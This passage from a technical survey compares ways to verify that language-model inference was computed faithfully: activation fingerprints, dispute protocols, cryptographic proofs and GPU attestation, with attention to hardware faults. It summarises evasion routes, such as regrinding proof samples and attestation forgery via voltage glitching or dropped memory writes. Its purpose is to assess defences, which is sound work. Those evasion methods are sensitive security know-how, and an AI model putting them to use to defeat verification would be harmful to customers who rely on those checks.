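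Karvonen and colleagues offer an alternative, Activation-DiFR, that uses the whole list of activations. Both parties multiply the list by the same random matrix, which condenses thousands of values into a few, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results. Every activation contributes, so an error outside the top 128 can still be detected. The method detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. However, a brief fault may disturb only one token, whereas 4-bit weights disturb them all.

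Fingerprints of either kind show that the activations match the text, but not that the model chose the text. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining fingerprints with the token check when a customer needs the most assurance. This would also help with faults in the final scoring step, since the verifier would compare the chosen token as well as the values that led to it.

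### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for every operation in the model, such as a single matrix multiplication. The model's owner first publishes commitments to the weights, the sequence of operations and the tolerances. The provider answers a request and posts a commitment to the result. Anyone with comparable hardware may then rerun the request, and if nobody objects within a set time, the result becomes final.

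If a challenger's result differs by more than the tolerance, the provider divides the calculation into consecutive parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the first one whose output is wrong. They keep dividing that part in the same way until a single operation remains, with inputs that both sides accept. With two parts per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds on the four models tested. The challenger's work required 0.39 to 1.24 times as much arithmetic as one run of the model.

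Comparing one operation at a time limits how much rounding error builds up in honest runs. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes audits of proprietary models by recomputation, the numerical difference between honest runs grew with the number of layers the auditor recomputed at once. Yao and colleagues saw no steady growth with depth in their models, though they worked mostly in a more precise number format.

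The last step is to decide whether the disputed operation is wrong, and TAO has two ways to do this. One uses a theoretical limit on rounding error. Under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, each basic operation has a relative error of at most u, which is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. If a chip adds up n numbers x_1 to x_n one after another, the total can be wrong by at most

γ · (|x_1| + … + |x_n|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

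For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. This strict bound holds even if every rounding error has the same sign. Rounding errors usually cancel partly, so the team also uses a probabilistic bound that grows with the square root of n and holds with at least 99.93% probability. For the same sum, it replaces γ with about 0.000015, making the bound 16 times tighter.

The other way relies on measurement. The team ran 50 inputs per model on four types of Nvidia GPU, recorded how much the results of each operation differed, and set the tolerance at three times the largest differences. For the two language models they analyzed, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, errors from honest runs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. To apply these tolerances, a committee reruns the disputed operation and votes.

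Yao and colleagues then attacked their own scheme. Their attacker knew the model, the input and all the tolerances, and added small errors throughout the calculation to change the model's prediction to a chosen target. The table shows the highest success rate in any group of targets.

| Check on the disputed operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured tolerance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
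| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Strict worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 2.4% for theoretical bounds applies to the probabilistic version. The strict bound, the only one that can never reject a correctly rounded result, was much easier to exploit. The measured tolerances stopped all 1,250 attempts on each model, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.24%. They also caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs.

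These results are fairly reassuring about small faults. The attacker coordinated errors across the whole model to push toward the same wrong answer, which random faults would not do. Larger faults should be easy to detect by rerunning the request. The undervolted AMD cards made errors of around 0.14%, or 0.0014 for a value near 1, while typical honest errors on Qwen3-8B were between 0.000001 and 0.00001. A measured tolerance would probably expose such faults, but the theoretical bounds for that model were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01 and might let them through.

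The tests used 32-bit arithmetic, where TAO's settings added only 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time. With bfloat16, the tolerance would have to be wider, and an error of 0.14% could fall within it.

TAO assumes that hardware follows IEEE 754, but a chip with timing violations does not. A faulty multiplier can be wrong by any amount, so the theoretical bound no longer limits its errors. The scheme still works if the provider's chip is faulty, because the bound describes what a healthy chip could return and a result outside it is evidence of a problem. The assumption matters more for the machines that do the checking. A challenger with a faulty GPU might dispute a correct answer and lose its deposit. A fault during the original measurements would be worse. The tolerance depends on the largest difference seen, so one wrong value could raise the maximum permitted error for that operation in every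 later check.

The penalties are also the same for all errors. A provider that loses a dispute forfeits a deposit, even if it is an honest startup whose rented server miscalculated. This may encourage startups to choose reliable hosts, but it cannot deter a fault that nobody knows about.

### Requiring an exact match

A verifier who can reproduce a calculation bit for bit needs no tolerance and can detect even the smallest fault in the compared values. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) achieves this by rewriting the model's operations so that every GPU adds numbers in the same order. The customer sends the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one operation, much as in TAO, and recomputes only that operation.

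The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one provider computed correctly. If all of them are wrong in different ways, the referee rejects all but one and accepts the remaining wrong answer. If they all return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute.

Verde costs about four times as much as normal inference. Its fixed ordering nearly doubled inference time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the customer pays at least two providers. It works only with 32-bit numbers so far, and only when each provider runs the model on a single GPU.

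Exact matching may not have to slow inference down. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, already give repeatable results at full speed if the provider records enough about how each calculation ran. The exception is software that uses atomic functions, which can combine numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also used a software emulator to reproduce the outputs of several Nvidia GPUs bit for bit, so the verifier does not need the same model of GPU as the provider.

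The emulator must copy details that manufacturers do not fully document. *Hawkeye* (2026), another project on reproducing GPU results, lists the rounding method, the treatment of extremely small numbers and the order of additions inside Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units. Providers can also make their own output repeatable. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have adopted software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. LLM-42 lets the model generate tokens quickly, then replays them in short stretches under fixed conditions and rolls back if any token differs. This is meant to remove ordinary rounding differences, but it should also correct some brief hardware faults.

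Requiring an exact match makes a rounding-sized fault as easy to detect as a large one, even if the fault would not have changed the text. Some honest providers would then fail checks over harmless errors. A verifier might still prefer exact matching, because frequent tiny errors are an early warning that a chip is running too close to its limits.

### Requests that nobody reruns

None of these methods detects a fault in a request that nobody checks. Yao and colleagues suggest a typical target of catching a cheating provider 5% of the time, which can make cheating unprofitable if the penalty is large enough. But at that rate, a single faulty result would have about a 95% chance of becoming final, however large the error.

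Running every request on two providers, as Verde can, closes this gap but doubles the compute. VeriLLM is designed to make checks require little enough compute to be routine. It also has verifiers submit randomly sampled intermediate values with their verdicts, so that they can't approve a result without doing the work.

A sampled check can still help a customer who becomes suspicious later. If the provider keeps the prompt, reply, settings and seed, a verifier can replay that request with DiFR weeks afterward. TOPLOC fingerprints allow the same if the provider made them at the time. This works best for answers that look odd or turn out to matter, because a wrong number in a fluent reply may never give anyone a reason to check it.

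### A healthy second machine and a clean copy of the weights

Rerunning a request on the chip that produced it is a weak check, because the chip may repeat its error, as Intel's processors often did in the Plundervolt experiments. Two faulty chips are less likely to make identical errors, so a faulty GPU on the verifier's side will more often lead the verifier to reject a correct answer than to approve a wrong one. These false alarms still cause harm, because people may respond by widening the tolerance or ignoring the results.

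Separate chips may also share a cause of failure. They can have the same power supply, cooling system, energy-saving policy or host operator. Arun and colleagues warn that Verde needs providers that are unlikely to "suffer related faults", and give sharing a data center as an example of what to avoid. Two startups could easily rent servers in the same building without knowing it.

VeriLLM draws its verifiers from the same pool of GPUs that answer requests, and doesn't tell each machine which job it is doing. This stops an operator from behaving well only during checks. It also means a machine undervolted to save electricity stays undervolted when it acts as a verifier. Wang and colleagues assume that most verifiers across the network are honest, and they let a losing party appeal once to a newly drawn group. Their analysis covers verifiers that lie or skip work to save money. An honest owner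 with a faulty GPU does neither but may still vote wrongly, so the network needs most of its verifiers to have working GPUs as well as honest owners.

The machines used to set the tolerance must also work correctly. Karvonen and colleagues specify trusted hardware for this step, and *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses clean GPU outputs. If a host operator supplied measurements from GPUs that already made occasional errors, the accepted range would include those errors.

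The verifier also needs a trusted copy of the weights. The verifier can check its copy against a commitment to the published weights, but the commitment does not show what is in the provider's GPU memory after loading. If a memory fault has changed a weight there, a verifier with a clean copy can detect the effect on the output. A verifier who copied the weights from the provider's running server would copy the changed weight too, and the two runs would match.

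Anyone can check an openly published model by downloading clean weights and running them on other machines. For closed models such as Claude or GPT, only the provider or an auditor with special access can do this. A provider that checks its own output can catch accidental faults if it uses machines that do not share power or cooling with the ones under test, but this does little for a customer who distrusts the provider.

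## Checking by cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof can let the customer of a closed model check a reply without access to the weights. The provider does extra work to produce the proof, and the verifier can check it on an ordinary CPU.

### The claim and the check

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a proof system that covers every step from the prompt to the reply. It starts with a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that ties the provider to those exact weights. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment.

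For each request, the provider claims that the committed model, given this prompt, these sampling settings and this random seed, produces exactly this reply. The customer contributes a random number to the seed, so the provider cannot pick a seed that suits it. The claim also covers the rule for when to stop writing, because otherwise the provider could cut a reply short and prove the shorter version.

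The provider has to back this claim with a trace, the full list of intermediate values in the calculation. The proof must show that each value follows from earlier ones, which means that every matrix product is correct, every rounding follows the agreed rule and every token is the one the sampling rule gives. The provider commits to the trace, then answers random challenges about it. The challenges come from a hash of the provider's own messages, so the verifier doesn't have to be online.

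A little algebra explains why a few random challenges can expose one wrong number among millions. Any list of 2^n numbers defines a polynomial in n variables, which takes those numbers as its values at the 2^n points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Suppose the entry at point x is wrong by δ. At a random point r, the polynomial is then wrong by

δ · ∏ (r_j x_j + (1 − r_j)(1 − x_j))

where the product runs over the n coordinates. This is zero only if one of the factors is zero, and exactly one value of r_j makes a given factor zero. Sable picks each r_j from about 2^124 possibilities. For a list of 16 million numbers, n is 24, so the wrong entry escapes notice with a probability of at most 24/2^124, or less than one in 10^35.

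That probability does not depend on the size of δ, so a small error in the trace is as easy to detect as a large one. Schemes based on recomputation usually need a tolerance, which can hide small faults. Sable needs none because its version of the model uses only integers, so honest runs never differ.

The verifier doesn't need the whole polynomial, because a procedure called sumcheck reduces a claim about an entire matrix product to claims about the values of a few polynomials at random points. The provider then shows that those values match its commitments. The arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so two numbers that differ by that prime look identical. Sable therefore also proves limits on the size of the intermediate values. Solberg puts the chance of getting a false claim past any one round of challenges at about 2^−103, a figure that includes the protection from a computational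 puzzle that slows each attempt.

### Faults in the server and faults in the prover

Sable's proof covers only the reply, not the machine that generated it. The prover takes the finished reply and recomputes the trace from the committed weights. If a voltage fault changed a token during generation, the correct trace leads to a different token, and the provider cannot produce a valid proof. The same is true if a bad multiplier, a software bug or a smaller model changed the token.

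One wrong token is enough to make the proof fail. DiFR needs batches of tokens because an honest run can also return an unexpected token, but this cannot happen with exact integer arithmetic. If the fault left every token unchanged, the proof correctly succeeds.

The prover's hardware can also fail, and it has more time to do so because proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. If a GPU corrupts one inference in 10,000 and errs at the same rate per second while proving, roughly one proof in 220 will contain an error.

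Such an error should nearly always make the proof fail. A wrong value in the trace breaks the relation between that value and its neighbors, and a wrong value elsewhere in the proof breaks one of the verifier's equations. A false claim would pass only if the fault produced values that happened to satisfy random challenges. A fault therefore usually makes the verifier reject a proof of a correct reply, which is a loss of completeness rather than soundness.

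The evidence for this is mostly mathematical. Solberg corrupted the messages of a proof for a small two-layer model, one at a time, and required the verifier to reject each version. That is the closest published test to a faulty prover, but a real fault early in the calculation could alter many later messages at once. Nobody seems to have published a test of a prover running on an undervolted chip.

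A provider can check its own proof before sending it, and run the prover again on another machine if the check fails. The second attempt should succeed if the error was in the proving, but every attempt will fail if the reply itself is wrong, so an honest provider can find out which machine miscalculated. The customer sees only that a proof is missing, and should treat the reply as unverified whatever explanation the provider gives.

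The machine that commits to the weights and the machine that checks the proofs still have to work correctly. If a memory error damages a closed model's weights before the provider commits to them, later proofs will be valid for the damaged model. The verifier also needs a computer that the provider can't disturb, because a fault could make it accept an invalid proof. Tang and colleagues used a clock fault to make a phone accept a signature it should have rejected.

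### The cost of proving everything

Proofs of whole language models are recent. In 2024, *zkLLM*, by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, proved a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on an Nvidia A100, according to Solberg. Sable proves a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model much faster, on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 server GPU.

| Text covered | Proving time | Multiple of inference time | Cost of GPU time | Proof size | Checking time on one CPU core |
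|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 50 | 6.4 cents | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Four sequences of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 45 | 18 cents | 239 MiB | 27 s |
| One sequence of 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 | 28 cents | 346 MiB | 40 s |

The multiples are relative to Solberg's own integer inference software. The first proof takes about 90 times as long as inference on a standard 8-bit floating-point server. Verde's reruns take about four times as much work as normal inference, so a full proof still takes more than ten times as much work as Verde's reruns.

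Each Sable proof also reveals parts of the trace and the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct every weight, so only providers of open models can currently use the system. But a customer of an open model could recompute the reply with far less computation, so Sable mainly helps a verifier who has no GPU large enough for the model, or who does not want to trust whoever does the recomputing.

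A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, would solve this problem. Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, is zero-knowledge and handles a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, however, its default setting checks only the one token that follows a given stretch of text, so a fault that changed any other token would go undetected. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard that doesn't require each token to have been the model's first choice.

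### The integer model and the served model

This exactness depends on integer models, but most providers use floating-point formats such as bfloat16, and converting a model to integers changes its answers. Solberg compared the two versions of the Qwen model on text from Wikipedia and found they chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, found about 85% agreement for TinyLlama, a much smaller model.

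Suppose a provider serves the floating-point version and proves the integer one. If each token had an 86.3% chance of matching, independently of the others, about 5% of 20-token replies would match throughout. The real share is probably higher, since models predict their own text more easily than Wikipedia's. But the provider would still often be unable to prove an honest reply, and a customer could not tell such a failure from a hardware fault. Lim and Yong point out that a proof of the integer replay is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place.

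The provider can avoid this by serving the integer model too. Faithful inference includes using the agreed number format, so a customer who agrees to the integer version gets faithful output from it. In Solberg's tests, the integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on grade-school math problems, against 88.6%. It generated text about as fast as an 8-bit floating-point server when handling one request at a time, and at 79% of that server's speed when handling 32 at once.

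Those losses seem small enough for many uses, but to offer any proofs, a provider would have to replace its inference software and accept a slightly worse model. That is a lot to ask of a company whose customers have not demanded proofs.

### Proving only a sample

Another way to reduce the work of proving is to prove only part of the calculation. In Lim and Yong's Sampled Layerwise Proofs, the provider divides the calculation into chunks and commits to the values at each boundary. After it has committed, a random challenge selects the chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks as well, which link the committed values to the prompt and the reply.

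Proving all 47 chunks of TinyLlama took 1,256 seconds, while proving seven took 277 seconds, or 22% as long. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, proving five of 163 chunks took 21 minutes, and the verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. But producing the integer trace took about 13.5 hours on a large CPU server.

A brief hardware fault is close to the worst case for this method because it makes only one chunk invalid. The faulty chunk's output does not follow from its input, but every later chunk correctly processes the wrong value it receives. Lim and Yong note that an attacker who wants exactly one invalid chunk has to recompute everything after it. When a fault occurs in the middle of a run, the rest of the run does this automatically.

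In the 70-billion-parameter test, three of the five proved chunks were chosen at random from 161 candidates. If one of those candidates were bad, the sample would include it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. With 20 random chunks, the probability would be 12.4%. The provider always proves the last chunk, which contains the final scoring step, where errors are most likely to change the answer.

A dishonest provider that can work out the sample from its own commitments can change a commitment slightly, look at the new sample, and repeat until the sample misses the bad chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in a test on the small GPT-2 model. Lim and Yong therefore want someone else to supply the challenge after the provider has fixed its commitments.

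*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) provides less certainty but has much lower overhead. It names hardware faults as one way a model's computation can go wrong unnoticed. The provider commits to the model's intermediate values and later opens the ones a verifier requests. An algorithm picks the layers that matter most. For Llama 2, the scheme added 0.97% to the provider's inference time, and checking took 0.12% of the inference time.

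A commitment, however, only shows that a value has not changed since the provider committed to it. If a faulty chip computes a wrong value, the provider's commitment to that value is still valid, just as ECC memory stores a wrong product with matching check bits. Baser and colleagues state that their protection against wrong outputs is statistical and depends on which layers the verifier challenges. Only the checks on the commitments have a negligible chance of error.

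### Sampling a floating-point run

The sampled proofs in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) let the provider run its usual software in its usual number format, without an integer model. Monitoring code records the inputs and outputs of each operation. After the reply is finished, the provider commits to these records and proves a random sample of blocks, each roughly one matrix multiplication or attention step. The proof is designed to hide the weights, the hidden prompts and the model's private reasoning.

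For each sampled block, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded input and checks that the recorded output is within an error limit of the result. The limit comes from how each operation rounds, as with TAO's theoretical bounds. None of 392,928 honest blocks from two small models exceeded its limit.

For most operations, the typical error limit was between 0.4% and 3% of the value, so blocks with errors of around 0.14%, like those on the undervolted AMD cards, would usually pass even if the sample included them.

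Larger errors count as bad blocks, and the provider's proof fails if the sample contains one. If a fraction f of the computation is bad and the proof checks k random samples, the chance of catching the problem is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Song's default is 105 samples from each of three pools. One pool covers prompt processing, one the computation behind the generated text, and one the choice of each token. The table also gives results for 691 samples, the scheme's strictest listed setting.

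| Share of the computation that is wrong | Caught with 105 samples | Caught with 691 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| One tenth | 99.998% | Almost certainly |
| One block in 100 | 65% | 99.9% |
| One block in 1,000 | 10% | 50% |
| One block in 10,000 | 1.0% | 6.7% |

This simplifies the actual scheme, which samples blocks more often when they take more computation. The scheme also counts a part of the computation as bad if certain blocks that part depends on are bad, so the real chance of catching a single fault may be a few times higher. Even so, one bad block in 10,000 is not an extreme case. A 28-layer model in Song's tests had roughly 200 blocks per token, so that rate means a single bad block in a reply of about 50 tokens.

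Lasting damage is easier to detect. Suppose a flipped bit in a stored weight corrupts a matrix multiplication that accounts for 0.5% of the work on every token. The formula then gives a 41% chance of detection over one reply and about 93% over five, provided the errors exceed the limits.

A fault in the final scoring step is also more likely to be detected than most. For each sampled token, the proof recomputes the scores from the model's last recorded values and checks that the sampling rule allows the token. If such a fault changed one token in a 500-token reply, 105 samples would catch it about 19% of the time. A fault earlier in the model would pass this check, because the wrong token is consistent with the wrong values that produced it.

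### What the threshold allows

Song's formal guarantee covers only large amounts of bad computation. At the default setting, it covers a reply only if at least half of the computation in one of the two computation pools, measured by cost, is bad, or if at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. The chance that even one such reply passes during the whole life of the service is less than one in a trillion. The paper lists small tampering with output tokens as a non-goal.

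The guarantee is weaker than the table might suggest because a dishonest provider can make many proofs of the same reply, discard those whose samples hit a bad block, and send one whose samples missed them all. When a tenth of the computation is wrong, about one attempt in 64,000 succeeds, and a determined provider might well be able to make that many. When half is wrong, no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

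Song aims to catch providers who cheat to cut costs, and a high threshold suits that aim. Serving a cheaper model makes practically every block wrong. When a test provider secretly compressed its weights to 4 bits, blocks worth 68% of the computation were wrong, and the rule about dependent blocks raised that to 100%. A provider that cheats on only a small part of the work saves little money. A hardware fault saves no computation and may spoil only one block, so it is well outside what Song aims to catch.

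Lowering the threshold requires more samples, and proving costs rise roughly in proportion.

| Threshold | Samples across the three pools | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Sampling stops being worthwhile long before the threshold is low enough to correspond to a single fault. By Song's formula, a threshold of one in 10,000 would take about 728,000 samples per pool, so proving all 10,000 blocks would take less computation.

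The default setting is already slow. With 315 samples, an early version of the prover took more than an hour for a 152-token exchange with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, about 1,000 times as long as the inference. A newer version, run on a faster GPU with 153 samples, took about 100 times as long as the inference. Relative to inference, even this sampled proof takes at least twice as long as Sable's complete proof of a far larger model, probably because FlashProve-Next also has to hide the model and allow for floating-point rounding.

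To keep the total proving work manageable, Song suggests proving about 1% of replies. At that rate, with 105 samples per pool, the check would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching a fault that affects one block in 10,000.

### When an honest proof fails

The error limits in FlashProve-Next assume that the hardware and software round as the provider has declared. If they don't, an honest provider's proofs fail, but cheating does not become easier. Song found this problem in the machine-learning library PyTorch, whose default settings let some sums round more coarsely than the declared rules allow. In two kinds of matrix multiplication, 2,268 of 3,024 results exceeded their error limits by a factor of up to 31, although the hardware was working normally. A failed proof therefore reveals no more about its cause than a mismatch found by recomputation.

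Song has the provider respond to crashes, failed storage and timeouts by announcing an outage that covers all customers in that part of the service. For a numerical error, the provider discloses the incident and then fixes or withdraws the configuration. A GPU that silently miscalculates once fits neither procedure well, because its error would look numerical but a new configuration would not repair the chip.

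Retrying a failed proof could hide the problem. A retry in FlashProve-Next's standard mode draws new samples, so if the first proof failed because it sampled the one bad block in 10,000, the second would miss that block about 99% of the time. An honest provider whose software automatically retries failed proofs could therefore send a wrong reply with a valid proof and never learn of the chip error.

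The 153-sample version can prevent this, because a customer or auditor supplies the random seed after the provider has committed to the run, and the provider cannot draw again. A provider using the standard mode would need to keep records of every failed proof and recheck the block that caused the failure.

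## Trusted hardware and attestation

Proving a whole reply with Sable takes at least 41 times as long as generating it. Running the model inside a TEE adds far less work. Nvidia, which calls its version confidential computing, tested a Qwen 3.5 model on its Blackwell GPUs and reported minimal overhead. In the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) explains that the GPU still does its arithmetic at full speed on unencrypted numbers in its own memory. Only data entering or leaving the chip needs encryption, and for a language model that is mostly short pieces of text.

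The drawback of attestation is that it gives the verifier evidence only about the machine, so the verifier must trust the machine to compute the result correctly. The value of this evidence depends on what the GPU reports about itself and whether anyone can forge the report.

### From the factory key to the signed report

Nvidia's GPUs cannot provide this protection alone. They need a CPU whose TEE protects a whole virtual machine, such as one with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The tenant's software runs in this confidential virtual machine, which is meant to keep the host operator from reading or altering it, and passes the heavy arithmetic to the GPU. Nertney describes how the GPU joins the protected area:

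1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a private key into each GPU's fuses, tiny components that store settings permanently. It keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one.
2. The host operator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. The reset wipes the GPU's memory and blocks unauthorized access to it.
3. As the GPU starts up, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It also records measurements, which are digital fingerprints of its hardware and software components.
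4. The GPU and the driver in the confidential virtual machine agree on a secret key. They use it to encrypt the data they exchange, and they attach a tag to each message that exposes any tampering.
5. The verifier sends a random number. The GPU returns a report that contains this number and the measurements, and signs it with an attestation key. A certificate links the attestation key to the factory key.
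6. Nvidia's attestation service checks the signature and certificates, then compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. The customer decides whether the result is good enough to go ahead.

The random number stops a dishonest operator from reusing an old report.

Nvidia publishes few technical details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) reconstructs the design from Nvidia's patents and from the traffic between its software and an H100, a data-center GPU. The evidence suggests that only one small security processor inside the GPU can read the factory key.

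Large models often run on several GPUs at once. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs, but the eight-GPU mode of the older Hopper generation does not.

The GPU's report covers only the GPU. To learn which software is running in the virtual machine, the verifier needs a separate CPU report containing a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, so Intel recommends checking both reports together and describes attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a common format for the combined result on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

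Even the combined result may not identify the model. If the software loads the weights after it starts, the initial measurement will not include them. The measured software then has to check the weights against a commitment, and the verifier has to confirm that the software performs this check.

### What the report covers

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every statement that a verifier receives about a GPU. The current version has 31 detailed claims, many of them about the validity of certificates.

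| Subject | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|
| Identity | The hardware model, the GPU's unique ID and the status of its certificates |
| Software | The driver and firmware versions, and whether the measurements match the reference values |
| Freshness | Whether the report contains the verifier's random number |
| Security settings | Whether secure boot and the debugging facilities are on or off |
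| Connections | The GPU's links to the switches that join it to other GPUs (optional) |

Nvidia's list of attestation claims does not include the GPU's voltage, clock frequency, temperature or memory error count, or the result of any test of its arithmetic. Intel added the state of a CPU voltage control to SGX attestation after the Plundervolt attack, but the Nvidia list has no equivalent.

The list does not itemize the measurements behind the overall match, so one of them could conceivably cover a power setting. It could hardly cover the operating point itself, because the attestation service compares each measurement with a fixed reference value. That works for firmware that should be identical on every healthy GPU, but voltage and frequency change constantly in normal use. A fixed measurement could at most confirm the limits on how far they may change.

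Nertney and Mandakolathur also list the threats that confidential mode is meant to resist, including software attacks, replaying old data and "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device to the connection between the CPU and GPU to read the data passing through. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. They do not mention voltage, clock frequency or fault injection.

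Whether this threat model covers an induced fault therefore seems to depend on how the attacker causes it. Nvidia's stated goals include stopping the host from altering a tenant's data. A host operator who used software to make the GPU miscalculate would be altering that data, so the attack should be in scope. Soldering a device to the circuit board would probably count as a sophisticated physical attack, which Nvidia excludes.

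An attack through the server's management controller is harder to classify. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks this controller from all of the tenant's data and lets it read only basic information about the card's health. That protects secrets, but Nertney and Mandakolathur do not explain whether the controller, or anything else the host operator controls, can still affect the GPU's supply voltage. PMFault used a management controller to change a CPU's voltage without reading any of the tenant's data.

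Confidential mode makes it harder for a hypervisor to change the GPU's power settings. Gu and colleagues note that the confidential virtual machine holds all the privileges needed to configure the GPU, and its driver sends commands to the GPU's control processor through an encrypted channel. A hypervisor like the one in the Lightning attack would need another route to the power settings, and it is unclear from Nvidia's white papers whether one exists.

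Nvidia also lists "fault injection countermeasures" among the features it added in the Turing and Ampere generations, which came before Hopper. The phrase appears in a list of firmware protections, so the countermeasures may protect the start-up checks rather than the arithmetic.

### A true report and a wrong answer

Suppose a startup serves an open model from a rented H100 in confidential mode. The GPU's multipliers sometimes finish too late, either because the host operator has found a way to lower the voltage or because the chip has aged. One late multiplication gives a wrong result, which changes one number in a reply.

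When a voltage or frequency fault corrupts a computation, every claim in the attestation report is still true. The GPU is genuine, its firmware and driver match the reference values, and its debugging facilities are off. The GPU encrypts the wrong result and adds a valid tag, so the CPU accepts it. Nertney warns that someone who alters encrypted traffic could introduce silent errors. Nvidia uses the tags to catch this, but they protect a result only after the GPU has computed it.

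Asking for a second report would not help, because it would contain the same true claims.

The GPU fault experiments are the most relevant evidence for this kind of failure. The attack in Lightning corrupted a calculation inside a container from outside it, and in the undervolting studies some consumer GPUs kept running while returning wrong numbers. Attestation checks the victim's code, the GPU's firmware and the keys, and none of these faults required changing any of them. If a data-center GPU in confidential mode failed in the same way, the verifier could not detect it from the attestation report.

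The experiments on consumer cards do not show that a host operator can push an H100 or a Blackwell GPU outside its safe operating point while it is in confidential mode, or that the chip would then return wrong numbers instead of crashing. Gu and colleagues tested H100s in confidential mode, but they examined the protection of data moving between the CPU and GPU.

The published attacks show a gap in what attestation covers, but they don't show that anyone can exploit it on current data-center hardware. The gap already matters for accidental faults. Meta's training interruptions show that hardware in large training clusters sometimes corrupts data, and an attestation report would not reveal those errors.

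Attestation can still help a verifier who recomputes replies, because the verifier cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. If a sound report shows that the provider ran the agreed software, and that software checks the weights, the verifier can rule out a swapped model. If the verifier then runs the same software on a healthy machine and the results still differ from the provider's by more than rounding explains, a hardware fault becomes a much more likely cause.

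### Forged reports

Researchers have also attacked attestation itself. A forged report is more useful to a dishonest provider than an arithmetic fault, because it lets the provider run any software and pass it off as the agreed software.

AMD's server CPUs contain a small security processor that, for AMD's SEV feature, holds the keys for encrypting virtual machines and signs the attestation reports. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team ran their own code on this processor by disturbing its voltage. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD processor that supported SEV at the time.

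The team extracted the keys that a CPU uses to prove its identity, which let them fake attestation reports. As evidence, they signed the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone can check against AMD's public keys. They could also decrypt a virtual machine's memory.

AMD's newer version of SEV ties each signing key to the firmware version, so that a key stolen through a firmware flaw stops working after an update. This did not help against the voltage attack, because the team obtained the underlying secret and could derive a valid key for any firmware version. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the team no official statement.

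This attack needed only one vulnerable processor and one successful voltage fault, against a start-up check, to steal keys that then worked without further faults. Unlike in the attacks on neural networks, the fault did not have to occur during the model's calculation or produce a particular wrong number. A provider who wanted to corrupt many replies through arithmetic faults would have to keep causing faults.

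A more recent attack forged Intel's attestation without a voltage fault. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The device drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. TDX encrypts memory but cannot detect when the contents are out of date.

The team used this device to make its own virtual machine pass as a trusted one. They replaced the measurement of the machine's initial contents with that of a legitimate program, and TDX then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. The forgery worked even in TDX's stronger memory-protection mode. In the default mode, the team could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory without changing its attestation status.

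The forged report comes from the CPU, but it also affects GPUs because the verifier relies on the CPU's report to identify the software that controls the GPU. A provider could combine a forged CPU report with a true one from a genuine Nvidia GPU. The GPU's firmware and driver would match the reference values while the virtual machine ran a cheaper model. Gu and colleagues write that any compromise of the confidential virtual machine also undermines the protection of the GPU.

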